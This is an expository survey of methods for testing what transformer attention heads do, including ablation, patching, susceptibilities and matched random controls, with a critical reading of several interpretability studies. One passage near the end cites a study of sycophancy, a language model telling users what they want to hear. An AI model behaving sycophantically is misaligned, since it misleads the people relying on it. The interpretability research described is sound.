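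Hitchcock and colleagues interpret a negative χ as a sign that the network suits states with many collisions, because more weight on those states would lower the expected loss. A positive χ means the network would do better with fewer collisions.

They computed the susceptibility χ in two ways, once varying only the attention heads' weights and once varying every weight in the network. The heads' susceptibility was positive early in training, then quickly became negative as the prediction error for colliding discs fell rapidly. The full model's susceptibility stayed flat, with no clear change of sign.

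Hitchcock and colleagues conclude that the attention heads help the network resolve collisions. This is good evidence that the measurement detects something real, because they measured the error on colliding discs separately. It is weaker evidence about the heads, because information can pass between discs only through attention, so a simulator that handles collisions must use it. The researchers expected the heads to be essential and used the experiment to check whether susceptibilities would detect this.

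The study doesn't classify or ablate individual heads. The sampling makes small changes to the weights of all 32 heads together, so the change of sign could come from a few collision detection heads or from a gradual change in many heads. The study also can't distinguish true detectors from partial ones.

The choice of ψ leaves another ambiguity. Discs at rest in a pile count as colliding, so ψ can be large even when nothing is bouncing. The susceptibility might therefore have changed sign when the heads learned to handle discs resting in a pile, rather than when they learned to handle impacts. Checking this at the same checkpoints would take little extra compute, because most of the compute goes into sampling the weights, and the same samples can be used for several choices of ψ. One such choice would count only the forces between discs that are approaching each other quickly.

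The result also depends on the sampling settings. Hitchcock and colleagues chose them by checking that the loss stabilized during sampling, without using the susceptibility. This makes it less likely that they tuned the settings to get the expected result, but they didn't systematically test whether other settings would change it.

Researchers have already measured susceptibilities for single heads in language models. *Structural Inference* (2025), which introduced the method, plots each head's susceptibility to different kinds of text over training. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) describes each token in its context by 16 numbers, one for each head of a 3-million-parameter model. According to *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), earlier work on a model of this size used such measurements to link repeated sequences in text to the heads that continue them.

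The same approach could test the labels in the disc simulator by varying one head's weights at a time and comparing each head's susceptibility to collision force with its collision detection score. If the labels are right, heads that score near 0.95 should generally respond more strongly to collision force than heads that score near 0. This would need a separate round of sampling for each of a network's 32 heads.

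## Testing a head's role by intervention

A collision detection score describes where a head attends, but the network may not use the head's output. To test whether it does, researchers change that output while the network runs and measure how the predictions change. They can do this in several ways, each suited to a different question.

### Replacing a head's output

Zero ablation replaces a head's output h_i with zeros at every position i to test whether the model needs the head at all. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, trace the method to Michel and colleagues, who in 2019 removed each of the 144 heads of BERT, a language model, one at a time and found that most contributed very little.

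Mean ablation replaces h_i with the head's average output over many inputs. The head then adds the same vector for every input, so the ablation tests whether the model's behavior depends on how the head's output varies with the input.

Patching replaces h_i with the head's output on another input. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Heads of Large Language Models*, distinguish it from ablation, which removes a component instead of replacing its output. The two inputs usually differ in one respect, and patching tests whether the head carries information about that difference. In the disc simulator, we could take two states that differ only in the position of one motionless disc, which overlaps a motionless neighbour by 0.01 in the first state and misses it by 0.01 in the second. The correct collision acceleration is 10 in the first state and 0 in the second. We could then run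 the network on the near miss with one head's output patched in from the overlap. If the predicted acceleration rises from 0 towards 10, that head carries information about the difference.

These methods can produce different results for the same head. If a head writes the same vector on every input, zeroing its output may badly damage the model's performance, while mean ablation and patching have no effect. Patching a head that detects collisions perfectly changes almost nothing if the same discs touch in the same way in both states, because the head's two outputs contain the same information.

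### Keeping later attention patterns fixed

A head can affect the prediction through the information it writes or by changing where later heads attend. In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) separate these effects with pattern-preserving ablation. They record every attention weight in an unmodified run, then run the model again with the head removed and all the other heads using the recorded weights. Removing the head can still change the values that later heads move, but not where those heads attend.

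For example, an induction head finds its target using information that an earlier previous-token head writes. If we zero the previous-token head and let later attention patterns change, the induction head loses its target and the prediction gets worse. If we zero it but hold the later patterns fixed, the induction head still attends to the right token and copies it, so the prediction should barely change. A large gap between the two results therefore means that the zeroed head matters mainly because it affects where later heads attend.

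Aoyama and Wilcox, however, found that both kinds of ablation gave similar results in their own experiments, which measured how well a language model's word predictions match human reading times.

### Blocking attention to one source

The methods above replace everything a head writes at a position. A narrower intervention stops the head at position i from attending to one source position j. We set the dot product q_i · k_j to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the attention weight α_ij zero. This tests whether the model depends on the information the head moves from j to i.

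In an ordinary transformer, blocking a source raises the head's weights on the other sources, because the weights must still sum to 1. If a head gives three sources weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 and we block the largest, the other two rise to 0.5 each, so each contributes ten times as much to the head's output. We could instead set the largest weight to zero after the softmax and leave the others unchanged, but then the weights add up to only 0.1, which never happens in normal operation.

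The simulator mostly avoids this problem because its heads can attend to a zero vector instead of a disc. If we block the only disc a head attends to, almost all of the freed weight goes to the zero vector. The head then behaves as it would if there were no neighbour, a situation that occurred many times in training.

### Damage that comes from the removal itself

Zeroing a head can hurt a model even if the head carries no information about the input. Suppose a head always writes a value between 4.9 and 5.1 in some direction, and later layers were trained with that value present. Zeroing the head moves the value by about 5, far outside the range those layers were trained on, and their outputs may be badly wrong. Mean ablation moves it by at most 0.1. A researcher who only zeroed the head would call it essential, although a constant could replace it.

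Zeroing a head can change the strength of other heads' signals through normalisation. Most transformers, including the simulator, rescale each vector to a standard size before passing it to the next component. Suppose a vector has two perpendicular parts, a constant part of length 3 from one head and a useful signal of length 1 from another. After the vector is rescaled to length 1, the signal has length 0.32. If we zero the first head, the rescaled signal has length 1, so later layers receive it at about three times its usual strength.

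Kadem and Zheng note that mean ablation reduces the risk of such unusual activations, but some risk remains because the average of a head's outputs may itself be a vector that the head never produces. Patching uses a real output but combines it with a context it didn't come from.

Researchers therefore need a matched random control, which is a randomly chosen set with the same number of heads from the same layers. Suppose removing five labelled heads lowers a model's accuracy by 8 points. If removing random sets of five lowers it by only 1 to 3 points, the labelled heads have an unusually large effect, but if random sets lower it by 6 to 10 points, they don't. The number of heads must match because removing more heads generally does more damage. The layers should match because a disturbance in an early layer passes through all the later ones.

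One random set isn't enough, because it might include an important head. With 20 random sets, a labelled set that is no different from them would still do the most damage about once in 21 tries.

### Heads that track the outline of an object

In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) chose heads by their attention patterns and then ablated them, with matched random controls. They studied seven vision transformers, each with 12 layers of 12 heads. Earlier work had found that the vectors for image patches contain information about which patches belong to the same object. Tartaglini and Lepori wanted to know whether the models get some of this information from continuity, the Gestalt psychology principle that people tend to see edges that form one smooth curve as parts of one object.

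They scored each head as follows:

1. They took an image of a single blob and chose a patch on its outline.
2. They measured the largest attention weight that the neighbouring outline patches gave to this patch.
3. They rotated the chosen patch by 90 or 270 degrees, which kept its pixels but broke the outline, and measured again.
4. They averaged each measurement over all the outline patches and divided the first average by the second, counting any ratio below 1 as 1.

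A score of 8 means that a patch gets eight times as much attention when it completes the outline. The rotation is a good control because the patch has the same contents and position in both cases, so a head that responded only to nearness or colour would score about 1.

The high-scoring heads were mostly in the first four layers. Attention in these heads fell steadily as Tartaglini and Lepori slid the patch out of line. They repeated the scoring on open curves and photographs of objects, and the scores from different kinds of image had an average correlation of 0.66. Two untrained models scored 1 in every layer except the first.

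To measure what the models knew about objects, the researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's vectors. For the vectors x and y of two patches, it estimates the probability that they belong to the same object as

σ(x W yᵀ + b)

where W and b are learned and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The training images contained two identical blobs, 5 to 12 pixels apart, so colour, texture and nearness gave little away.

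The probe was tested on intact blobs and on two scrambled versions, one with the patches rotated and one with the patches shuffled within the blobs. Depending on the model, accuracy in the best layer was 90.4% to 99.0% on intact blobs and 81.3% to 87.3% on the easier scrambled version, compared with about 50% for guessing. Continuity therefore helps, but the probe can achieve most of its above-chance accuracy without it.

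For each layer, Tartaglini and Lepori ablated the five highest-scoring heads in earlier layers by replacing each head's output with its average. They then measured how much more the probe's accuracy fell on intact images than on scrambled ones. This difference should be positive if the heads supply information about continuity. For comparison, they ablated 20 random sets of heads, each with the same number of heads per layer as the original five.

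Removing the continuity heads hurt the probe's performance more on intact images than on scrambled ones in the layer where this difference was largest. In at least one layer of each model, the difference was also typically larger than the one from removing random sets of heads. The researchers plot these effects but don't give numbers, and they call the ablation results positive but "somewhat preliminary".

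One reason for that caution is the choice of the best layer. The plots show the middle half of the random results for each layer, so an ordinary set of heads would land above that range a quarter of the time. Over 11 independent layers, the chance of this happening at least once is about 96%. The layers in one model aren't independent, so the true figure is lower, but beating the controls in one layer is still weak evidence.

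The probe's accuracy can also fall further on intact images because it starts higher. In one model it is 99.0% on intact blobs and 87.3% on scrambled ones. If an ablation destroyed a fifth of the above-chance accuracy in both cases, accuracy would fall by about 9.8 and 7.4 points, an excess of 2.4, even though the damage had nothing to do with continuity. A random set of heads that destroyed only a twentieth would have an excess of 0.6. Heads that matter more in general could therefore show a larger excess than the random controls without being specific to continuity. Comparing the fraction of above-chance accuracy lost in each case would correct for this.

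Many of the models also have far more than five heads that could count as continuity heads, so some of the random control sets probably include them. This would make the difference between labelled and random heads look smaller than it is.

Finally, because the probe is not part of the model, a drop in its accuracy shows only that the probe can extract less information from the vectors. The model may not have been using that information.

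### Content-sensitive and abstraction-sensitive heads

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, measured an effect on a model's own answers. They gave 142 people and 46 language models short problems about everyday situations. In one, a painting is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the question is where the painting is now. It is still north, because turning around makes no difference. People got 71% of answers right overall. Such problems were harder for both people and models when they involved a nearby object like a painting rather than a distant city.

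Studdiford and Lupyan asked which heads make a model's answers resemble people's. They focused on Gemma-4-12b, whose answers best matched the human data. Abstraction-sensitive heads should respond to the relation, such as "north of", while content-sensitive heads should respond to details that don't affect the answer, such as whether the object is a painting or a mountain.

Attention patterns played no part in the classification. The researchers wrote six variants of each problem, three with a different relation and three with different content. Let D be the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one. For each head, they compared

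D(original) − D(original, with the head's output patched in from a variant)

and averaged the result over problems. Content variants gave the head a content score, and relation variants gave it an abstraction score. They then ranked heads by the difference between the two. To cover more models, they estimated these effects by direct logit attribution, which measures how far a head's output pushes the final scores by itself and ignores its influence on later layers.

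The formulas keep the sign of each effect, which complicates the ranking. A head with a content score of 0.5 and an abstraction score of 0 has the same difference, 0.5, as a head with a content score of 0 and an abstraction score of −0.5, even though the second head doesn't respond to content on average. A head that responds strongly to both could be left off both lists.

The researchers zeroed the top-ranked heads of each type at every position, starting with one head and going up to half the heads in the model. Each time, they measured the correlation between D and human accuracy across problems. As a control, they zeroed the same number of heads chosen at random from the rest, drawing five random sets for each number.

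Removing even a few content-sensitive heads quickly reduced the match with people. Removing abstraction-sensitive heads reduced it less than removing random heads did. The table gives the regression coefficients, with standard errors in brackets. A larger coefficient means that removing content-sensitive heads caused a bigger loss relative to the comparison.

| Models and problems | Compared with random heads | Compared with abstraction-sensitive heads |
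|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12b, main problems | 0.21 (0.015) | 0.20 (0.015) |
| 15 models, main problems | 0.124 (0.009) | 0.138 (0.012) |
| Gemma-4-12b, problems that differ only in content | 0.608 (0.064) | 0.452 (0.083) |

These numbers may not be average differences in correlation. In the last row, the intact model's correlation with people was only 0.40, so a further loss of 0.608 would leave it well below zero. The regression also lets the effect vary with the number of heads removed, so the coefficients may describe only part of the curve. The standard errors are probably too small, because the top 11 heads include the top 10 and successive measurements therefore aren't independent.

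A more basic weakness of the control is that Studdiford and Lupyan don't describe matching the random heads by layer. Content-sensitive heads tend to be in earlier layers than abstraction-sensitive ones, and zeroing early heads disturbs more of the network, so layer alone could produce some of the difference in effect between the two groups. It could also explain why removing abstraction-sensitive heads does less harm than removing random ones. Random sets with the same number of heads in each layer as the tested set, like those of Tartaglini and Lepori, would help to separate the effect of layer from that of role, and mean ablation would reduce the damage from unusual activations.

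Removing content-sensitive heads also lowered the models' accuracy more than the other ablations did, so some of the lost resemblance to people may come from general damage. The researchers chose these heads for their effect on the answers, so the change in answers after removing them is less surprising than it would be for heads chosen by attention patterns alone.

### A proposed test of the collision detection heads

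Hitchcock and colleagues report no ablation in their April 2025 paper and say they studied the collision detection heads only "in isolation". They neither ran nor suggested the test proposed here.

Discs can exchange information only through attention, so zeroing all 32 heads would ruin the predictions for colliding discs regardless of how the heads were labelled. The test has to show that only the labelled heads pass information between colliding discs.

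The natural measure is the error in the predicted acceleration, the network's only output. Positions would be a poor choice, since an acceleration error of 10 moves a disc by only 0.00025 in one step. We would sort discs into four groups and measure the error in each:

- Discs in mid-air collisions touch another disc and have no wall within distance 2.
- Discs in wall contacts touch a wall and have no other disc within distance 2.
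- Free discs have no disc or wall within distance 2.
- Resting discs lie on other discs in a settled pile.

If about 4% of falling discs are touching another at any moment, 400 free-fall states would supply roughly a thousand colliding discs.

Mean ablation could give a false result here, although it would be the safer method for most models. Suppose a head writes 1 in some direction for a disc in contact and 0 for a free one, and 70% of discs in the data are in contact. Mean ablation would give every disc 0.7, which takes 0.3 from the discs in contact and adds 0.7 to the free ones. The model's predictions might then worsen more for free discs than for discs in contact, even though the head's label was right. Zeroing the head should leave predictions for free discs almost unchanged, because the head normally writes 0 for them.

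If the labels are right, the errors should change roughly as follows.

| Discs | Remove true heads | Remove partial heads that work only in settled states | Remove unrelated heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-air collisions | Large rise | Little change | Little change |
| Resting discs | Some rise | Some rise | Little change |
| Wall contacts | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Free discs | Little change | Little change | Little change |

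Wall contacts are most useful as a comparison, because they help distinguish a loss of information about other discs from a general shrinking of the network's outputs. Suppose removing some heads merely shrank all outputs by 10%. A colliding disc with a true acceleration of 30 would get an error of 3, while a free disc, whose true acceleration is 0, would get none, so the damage would look specific to collisions between discs. However, a wall contact of the same strength would also get an error of 3. A loss of information about other discs should leave predictions for wall contacts largely unaffected, because information about walls reaches each disc through the embedding, before any attention takes place.

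Resting discs are a weaker test because the contact forces on a motionless disc must cancel gravity, whatever it is lying on. The correct collision acceleration is therefore always 9.8 upwards, which the network could partly infer from the disc's own speed and height. A small rise in error on these discs would be only weak evidence against the labels, but a head that works only in settled states would also be hard to test. Adding states in which a disc strikes the pile would help with such heads, because the force then depends on the details of the impact.

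Before testing a partial head, we need to state the condition under which it detects collisions. We could find this condition from its attention on one set of states, then measure the errors caused by removing it on another set. For example, head 2-5 of run 2 appears to detect collisions only between settled discs, so removing it should not cause errors on mid-air collisions. True heads also detect collisions between settled discs and might compensate for its removal, so we should also compare the errors from removing only the true heads to those from removing both the true heads and head 2-5.

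The controls would have to come from the unrelated heads. In the third layer of run 2, at least four of the eight heads detect collisions. Suppose two are true, two are partial and four are unrelated. If we removed the two true heads and drew a control pair at random from the other six, the pair would include at least one partial head 60% of the time. Drawing from the four unrelated heads would avoid this, but they form only six pairs. Combining pairs from several layers would give enough sets for a comparison.

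We can also test the unrelated heads by removing them. Kadem and Zheng require of a faithful explanation that removing the parts of the model identified as important does harm, and that removing those identified as unimportant does not. In this simulator, a disc's correct acceleration never depends on discs it isn't touching, so we should be able to remove every unrelated head at once and still get accurate collisions. Mean ablation is worth trying as well as zeroing, because these heads may write large constants.

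Blocking attention between chosen discs would make the test more specific. When two discs overlap by 0.02 and approach at a speed of 1, each should accelerate at 30, in opposite directions. If we stop the true heads from reading disc B when they update disc A, the predicted acceleration for A should fall towards 0 while the prediction for B stays near 30. Blocking attention to a disc that is nearby but not touching should change neither prediction. General damage to the network would be unlikely to affect only the prediction for A.

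Several results would count against the labels:

- If removing the true heads raises errors in wall contacts as much as in mid-air collisions of the same strength, the heads don't have a role specific to collisions between discs.
- If matched sets of unrelated heads do as much damage to mid-air collisions, the collision detection score has failed to identify the heads that matter.
- If all the labelled heads in a run can go at once without much effect on mid-air collisions, the network must be getting the information from heads that the score missed.
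- If a partial head matters equally inside and outside its supposed condition, the condition is wrong.

Failing to find damage from removing one head is weaker evidence than the third result, because another head may compensate for the removal. By chance alone, removing the true heads would do more damage than removing their controls in all five training runs about 3% of the time.

Even a completely successful intervention would not show whether the heads detect contact or only nearness. Removing either kind of head would ruin the predictions for colliding discs but not for near misses, where the correct acceleration is zero.

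## When the attention pattern and the causal role disagree

Getting from a high collision detection score to the claim that a head detects collisions for the network takes three premises:

1. The head attends to discs that are touching.
2. The information it reads from those discs affects the network's output.
3. The network relies on this head for that information.

If all three premises hold, the natural conclusion is that the head performs the detection. The attention patterns in the April 2025 simulator paper support only the first premise. The later susceptibility study by Hitchcock and colleagues gives some support to the other two, but only for all 32 heads as a group.

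### How each step can fail

The first premise fails if the head attends to nearby discs whether or not they touch, which the published scores can't rule out.

A head's attention pattern can disagree with its causal role because the attention weight is only one factor in what the head writes. Suppose one head gives a touching disc a weight of 0.95, but the vector it would write at full weight has length 0.01. Another head gives the same disc a weight of only 0.2, but its vector has length 5. The first head adds a vector of length 0.0095 and the second adds one of length 1, about 100 times longer. Going by attention alone, we would call the first a true collision detection head and the second a weak one at best.

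Later parts of the network can also cancel what a head writes. Suppose head A writes 3 in some direction for every touching disc, and head B, in a later layer, writes −3 in the same direction. If nothing between them uses A's output, A has no effect on the prediction. The result of ablating A depends on how B computes its output. If B reverses whatever A wrote, removing A changes nothing. If B detects the contact separately, removing A leaves B's −3 behind. The predictions may then get much worse, which would make A look essential even though its output made no difference in the intact network.

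The third premise fails if another head supplies the same information. Kadem and Zheng point out that when two components do the same job, removing either has little effect but removing both has a large one. The second component may always do the job, or it may be a backup head, which contributes little until the first head is gone. In the simulator, for example, a fourth-layer head might attend to a touching disc only if the vector it updates lacks a record that an earlier head normally writes there. Removing the earlier head would then cause the fourth-layer head to attend to the disc.

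Removing two heads separately and then together helps to tell these cases apart. The table gives the rise in error, in made-up units.

| Relation between heads A and B | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each supplies half the information | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Either can supply all of it | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| B needs A's output, and the network needs B's | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A and B cancel each other | 2 | 2 | 0 |

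A backup head produces the second row too. To identify one, we would check whether B's output changes when A is gone.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion can be false. The simulator has collision detection heads in three successive layers. A second-layer head might find the touching disc and record its position, and a fourth-layer head might use that record to attend to the same disc and fetch its velocity. Removing the fourth-layer head would spoil the damping force, so the network relies on it, but the second-layer head would be the one that detects the collision. We could test this by removing the collision detection heads in the second layer and checking whether the fourth-layer head still attends to touching discs.

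### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers argued about a similar inference in 2019 and 2020, though they were asking which words explain a model's prediction rather than which head does a particular job. According to Kadem and Zheng, early work often treated attention weights as explanations. Clark and colleagues (2019), for example, found heads that link a verb to its object, such as "baked" to "cake", and heads that link a pronoun to the person it refers to.

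Jain and Wallace (2019) showed that attention weights very different from the learned ones could produce identical predictions. For example, if three sources have the values 2, 0 and 4, putting all the weight on the first gives an output of 2, and so does splitting it equally between the other two. Serrano and Smith (2019) found that removing highly attended words often changed little, while removing words with low weights sometimes changed a lot. Michel and colleagues (2019) ablated whole heads and found that those with the largest average weights weren't necessarily the most important.

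Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) responded by distinguishing plausible explanations, which make sense to people, from faithful ones, which reflect how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) then proposed tests of faithfulness. These include the two removal tests that Kadem and Zheng adopt and a requirement that an explanation stay the same for two models that compute the same function. Counts of heads fail this requirement because one can split a head in two without changing the layer's output.

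Kadem and Zheng add that the removal tests assume each component's effect is independent of the others, which is false when heads compensate for one another.

Jain and Wallace showed that a different attention pattern could have led to the same prediction. This result is narrower than the slogan "attention is not explanation" suggests, because the learned pattern may still be what led to the prediction in the actual model. But their result does mean that a sensible-looking pattern needs a separate test, and ablation became the usual one.

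### Ablating groups of heads in three language models

*Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) compared several signals that take little compute to measure, including attention patterns, with the results of ablation. It covers three language models of similar size. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are dense models, which use all their weights on every token. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has 64 subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token to a few of them.

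Xu labelled heads by how selectively they attend to particular positions. For example, a head counts as a previous-token head if it gives the previous token at least 30 times as much attention as a baseline of other positions. Other labels cover attention to the first token, the current token, and the position where an induction head should attend.

Xu formed the groups for ablation by clustering heads whose largest attention weights tended to be high on the same inputs. Xu recorded each head's largest attention weight on 2,000 inputs and counted it as high when it was above that head's median. Xu used the labels only to choose the number of clusters and to pick one cluster for testing. Many heads in the chosen groups had no label.

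The ablation test, which Xu calls closure, has four steps:

1. Run the intact model and record three things for each input: the loss, whether the top prediction is correct, and the logit of the correct token, which is its score before the softmax.
2. Zero the outputs of the group and record the same three things.
3. Do the same for five random groups with the same number of heads.
4. Subtract the random groups' average effect from the group's effect, and divide by the random groups' standard deviation. The result is a z-score.

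To pass, the ablation must raise the loss and lower both accuracy and the correct token's logit. At least one z-score should be beyond about 1.8, and at most one of the five random groups may raise the loss as much.

| Model and text | Heads removed | Change in loss | z, loss | z, accuracy | z, logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, synthetic repeats | 5 | +1.85 | +1.83 | −1.97 | −2.68 |
| Pythia, synthetic repeats | 25 | +2.69 | +2.05 | −1.16 | −2.06 |
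| OLMo, natural text | 10 | +1.44 | +36.4 | −50.6 | −50.9 |
| Pythia, natural text | 9 | +0.05 | +1.95 | −9.9 | −52.5 |
| OLMoE, natural text | 22 | −0.65 | −5.64 | −0.22 | −2.97 |

All four groups in the dense models pass, although Xu calls the second a weak pass.

#### How much the passes show

Z-scores based on five random control groups are unreliable because five values give imprecise estimates of the mean and standard deviation. If the effects follow a normal distribution, a group no different from the controls would still have a z-score beyond 1.8 in the damaging direction about 9% of the time on any one measure. The true standard deviation could also plausibly be almost three times the estimate, which would reduce a z-score of 6 to about 2. If we rank the groups instead, a group no different from the controls would do more damage than all five of them one time in six.

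The z-score of 36 for OLMo is high because the random groups on natural text, as Xu notes, happened to have very similar effects, with a standard deviation of 0.043 compared with 0.69 on synthetic text. It doesn't mean that this group had an exceptionally large effect. The same model's loss rose more on synthetic text, where the z-score was only 1.83.

The choice of control heads may also affect the z-scores. On synthetic text, Xu drew the random heads from the same layers as the group, and the z-scores were around 2. On natural text, the stated protocol is to draw them from the whole model, although the tested groups are in the first two layers of OLMo and the first four of Pythia. Removing early heads tends to do more damage, so some of the very large z-scores on natural text may be due to the layer rather than the group.

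The problem with the synthetic tests is different: OLMo can barely perform the task, which makes it hard to identify the heads that perform it. Before any ablation, OLMo predicted the correct token only 1% of the time. Its loss was 9.5, compared with about 10.8 for guessing uniformly among about 50,000 tokens.

Xu recommends the correct token's logit as the main measure, but a logit has no meaning on its own. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the prediction unchanged, as the formula for the loss shows:

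loss = log Σ_k exp(z_k) − z_correct

Here z_k is the logit of token k. In Pythia on natural text, the correct token's logit fell by 3.00 while the loss rose by only 0.05, so the first term must have fallen by 2.95. Xu interprets the small change in loss as a sign that later layers partly reconstruct what the group supplied. A simpler explanation is that the ablation lowered most of the logits that contribute substantially to the first term by about 3. The fall in accuracy from 27.9% to 21.1% is better evidence that these heads contribute something.

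#### The group that failed

In OLMoE on natural text, clustering produced almost no structure that matched the labels. Xu suspected that heads work together differently depending on which experts the model uses, and so sorted the inputs into four classes by expert use. In one class, with 637 inputs, the clusters matched the labels better than in any of ten random divisions of the same data. The group Xu chose from this class had 22 heads, only two of them labelled.

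Removing this group lowered the loss by 0.65 on the 637 inputs and by 1.25 on the other 1,363. Removing random groups lowered it by only 0.08 and 0.20. The regularity in the attention patterns that identified these heads had passed a careful statistical check, but by this measure the model predicted better without them.

The other measures are less clear. On the 637 inputs, the correct token's logit fell by 1.52, which counts as damage under Xu's criteria, and accuracy barely changed. The loss may have improved because the model was confidently wrong on many inputs. On the other 1,363 inputs, its average loss was 7.65, equivalent to giving the correct token a probability of about 1 in 2,000 each time. Any disturbance that made such a model less confident could lower its loss. This would also explain why removing random heads lowered the loss on natural text in all three models.

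The group failed the test, but this is weak evidence that these heads do harm. Xu also used only zero ablation and acknowledges that mean ablation or patching might give different results.

### Labelled heads at earlier checkpoints

Xu tested the labels more directly by taking the heads that met the 30-times threshold at the end of training and ablating them at earlier checkpoints. Two cases stand out:

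| Heads and checkpoint | Selectivity | z, loss | z, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token heads, OLMo, step 1,000 | 0.6 | +0.4 | −6.1 |
| Previous-token heads, Pythia, step 512 | 74 | −5.4 | +1.4 |

The OLMo heads attended less to the first token than to the baseline positions, but removing them still reduced accuracy. The Pythia heads were well above the threshold, but removing them did no measurable harm and, if anything, lowered the loss. Their output also varied in many directions across inputs, which some researchers take as a sign that a head computes something useful.

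Xu describes the first case as function without the attention pattern. The ablation shows that the heads mattered at step 1,000, but they may have had some other role then and started attending to the first token later. Heads also commonly attend to the first token by default, so "first-token head" may describe where a head attends when it contributes nothing. If so, there would be little reason for the pattern and the role to appear together. OLMoE provides some support for this. Between two later checkpoints, its first-token heads became six times as selective, while the z-score for accuracy barely changed, from −6.1 to −5.8.

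For OLMo, the evidence comes only from accuracy, since the effect on the loss was well within the range of the controls. But first-token heads with low selectivity also mattered in Pythia at step 1,000 and in OLMoE at step 5,000, so the finding doesn't depend on one set of controls.

In the Pythia case, the heads that would use the previous-token heads' output may not have formed yet. A previous-token head helps an induction head find its target, so without an induction head, the previous-token head's output could be useless or even slightly harmful. This explanation is a guess, and Xu leaves the cause open. One could test it by checking whether removing the previous-token heads starts to hurt performance at the checkpoint where induction heads appear.

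*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) reports an important head in a trained model whose attention pattern is not unusual. The paper studies sycophancy, a language model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The head did not stand out on any of the paper's six measures, which include the entropy and span of a head's attention, and the researchers found it only by ablation. Selecting heads by their patterns can therefore miss important heads as well as pick out unimportant ones.

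### Repetition heads and novelty heads

*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* tests models on completing patterns such as AAABAAA, where the answer is B. The brain-matched heads include repetition heads, which attend more to repeated symbols, and novelty heads, which attend more to a symbol that occurs once. The researchers ranked every head in 17 language models by how closely its attention matched each type, then zeroed increasing numbers of heads from the top of each ranking. For comparison, they zeroed the same numbers of random heads.

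Removing repetition heads hurt accuracy more than removing random heads, by up to 11.2 percentage points. Removing novelty heads usually hurt accuracy less than removing random heads, and was never more than 0.3 points worse. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing 800 novelty heads only reduced accuracy from 71.5% to 63.5%, while removing 800 random heads typically left it below 50%.

Where a head attended didn't distinguish the heads that mattered most from the novelty heads, which the model could largely do without. The novelty heads' pattern looks useful because they attend to the symbol that occurs once, which is the correct answer in five of the eight types of sequence. The researchers also selected heads by their estimated effect on the answer, and removing those heads lowered performance by up to 42.6 points more than removing random heads did. In the same five types of sequence, those heads attended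 to the same symbol as the novelty heads.

The paper suggests that softmax may be partly responsible for the disagreement, because a head must put its attention somewhere even when its output has little influence. The disc simulator's heads can attend to the zero vector instead, so their attention to touching discs is less likely to be a by-product of this constraint. But training doesn't penalise a head for attending to a touching disc if the head's output has no effect.

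The random heads weren't matched by layer, and a smaller test in Llama-3.1-70B suggests that this matters. Removing 130 repetition heads lowered accuracy by 5.5 points, while removing 130 novelty heads from roughly the same layers lowered it by 15. This reverses the main result, so part of the difference between the two types may come from where most novelty heads are in the network. The claim that novelty heads matter little holds for the ranking as a whole, but apparently not in every layer.

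In the smaller test, even with the repetition heads removed, a classifier could still identify the type of sequence every time from the outputs of later heads. The model therefore didn't need the repetition heads to represent the pattern, though they helped it answer.

### Heads that share one subtask

A simpler task shows that many heads can carry the same information. *Do Attention Heads Compete or Cooperate during Counting?* (Zsámboki, Fraknói and colleagues, 2025) trains a one-layer transformer with 16 heads on strings of 0s, 1s and 2s that end in "=". The model has to write 4 if there are more 1s than 0s and 5 otherwise, followed by an end marker. The 2s don't affect the answer.

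A single head can compare the number of 0s and 1s if, at "=", it gives every 0 and every 1 the same weight and ignores everything else. With 160 zeros and 190 ones, its output lies 54% of the way from the value vector for 0 to the value vector for 1. With the counts swapped, it lies 46% of the way, so a cut-off at 50% shows which digit is more common. One of the trained heads instead gave each 0 about 4,900 times the weight of each 1. Its output would be almost exactly the value vector for 0 in both cases, so the comparison would be lost.

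Zsámboki and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to each head's output to test whether the output contained the answer. For about half the heads, the classifier was over 98% accurate, and for about 40% it did little better than chance. When they set the attention weights by hand, so that heads ignored the 2s and gave 0s and 1s weights within a factor of ten of each other, the classifiers became nearly perfect for all heads. In this model, the attention pattern largely determines whether a head's output contains the answer.

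The model doesn't rely on any one of these heads alone. When all other heads were zeroed and the trained output layer was kept, only one head did better than guessing. The model needed all 16 for perfect accuracy, even though groups of three or four usually contained enough information for a nearly perfect classifier. This is because most heads also push the output towards 4 or towards 5 regardless of the input. These constant pushes help the model place the end marker, and they balance out only when all the heads are present.

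Removing one successful head could understate its role in counting, because the remaining heads still contain the answer. It could also overstate that role, because zeroing a head also removes its constant contribution, which would remain under mean ablation. These are inferences from how the model works, and Zsámboki and colleagues didn't run that comparison.

### What a null result shows

An ablation with no effect doesn't refute a head's label. The head may detect every collision and still be dispensable because other heads detect them too. The null result is evidence against the network needing this head, but the head's output may still contain information about collisions. A probe or a patching experiment would test directly whether it does.

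A faulty measurement can also hide an effect. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) examined existing code for ablating heads in GPT-2 small. The code zeroed a slice of the attention layer's output that seemed to belong to one head, but the layer had already mixed all the heads' outputs together. On a copying task, the effects measured this way had a correlation of only 0.057 with those from a correct ablation, and the two methods' lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

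Accuracy can also hide an ablation's effects. The same model got 99.5% of the copying examples right and none of the arithmetic ones. An ablation can't lower an accuracy of 0%, and it may make a model with nearly 100% accuracy less confident without changing its answers. Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the correct answer, which can change in both cases.

With the correct method, Huang chose the five most important heads on half of the copying examples and tested them on the other half. Removing one of them lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.051 for heads drawn at random from the same layers. Huang used 1,000 random draws instead of five. The additional draws took little extra computation because Huang removed each head once and then averaged different sets of single-head effects. This method can't detect redundancy between heads because it never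 removes two together.

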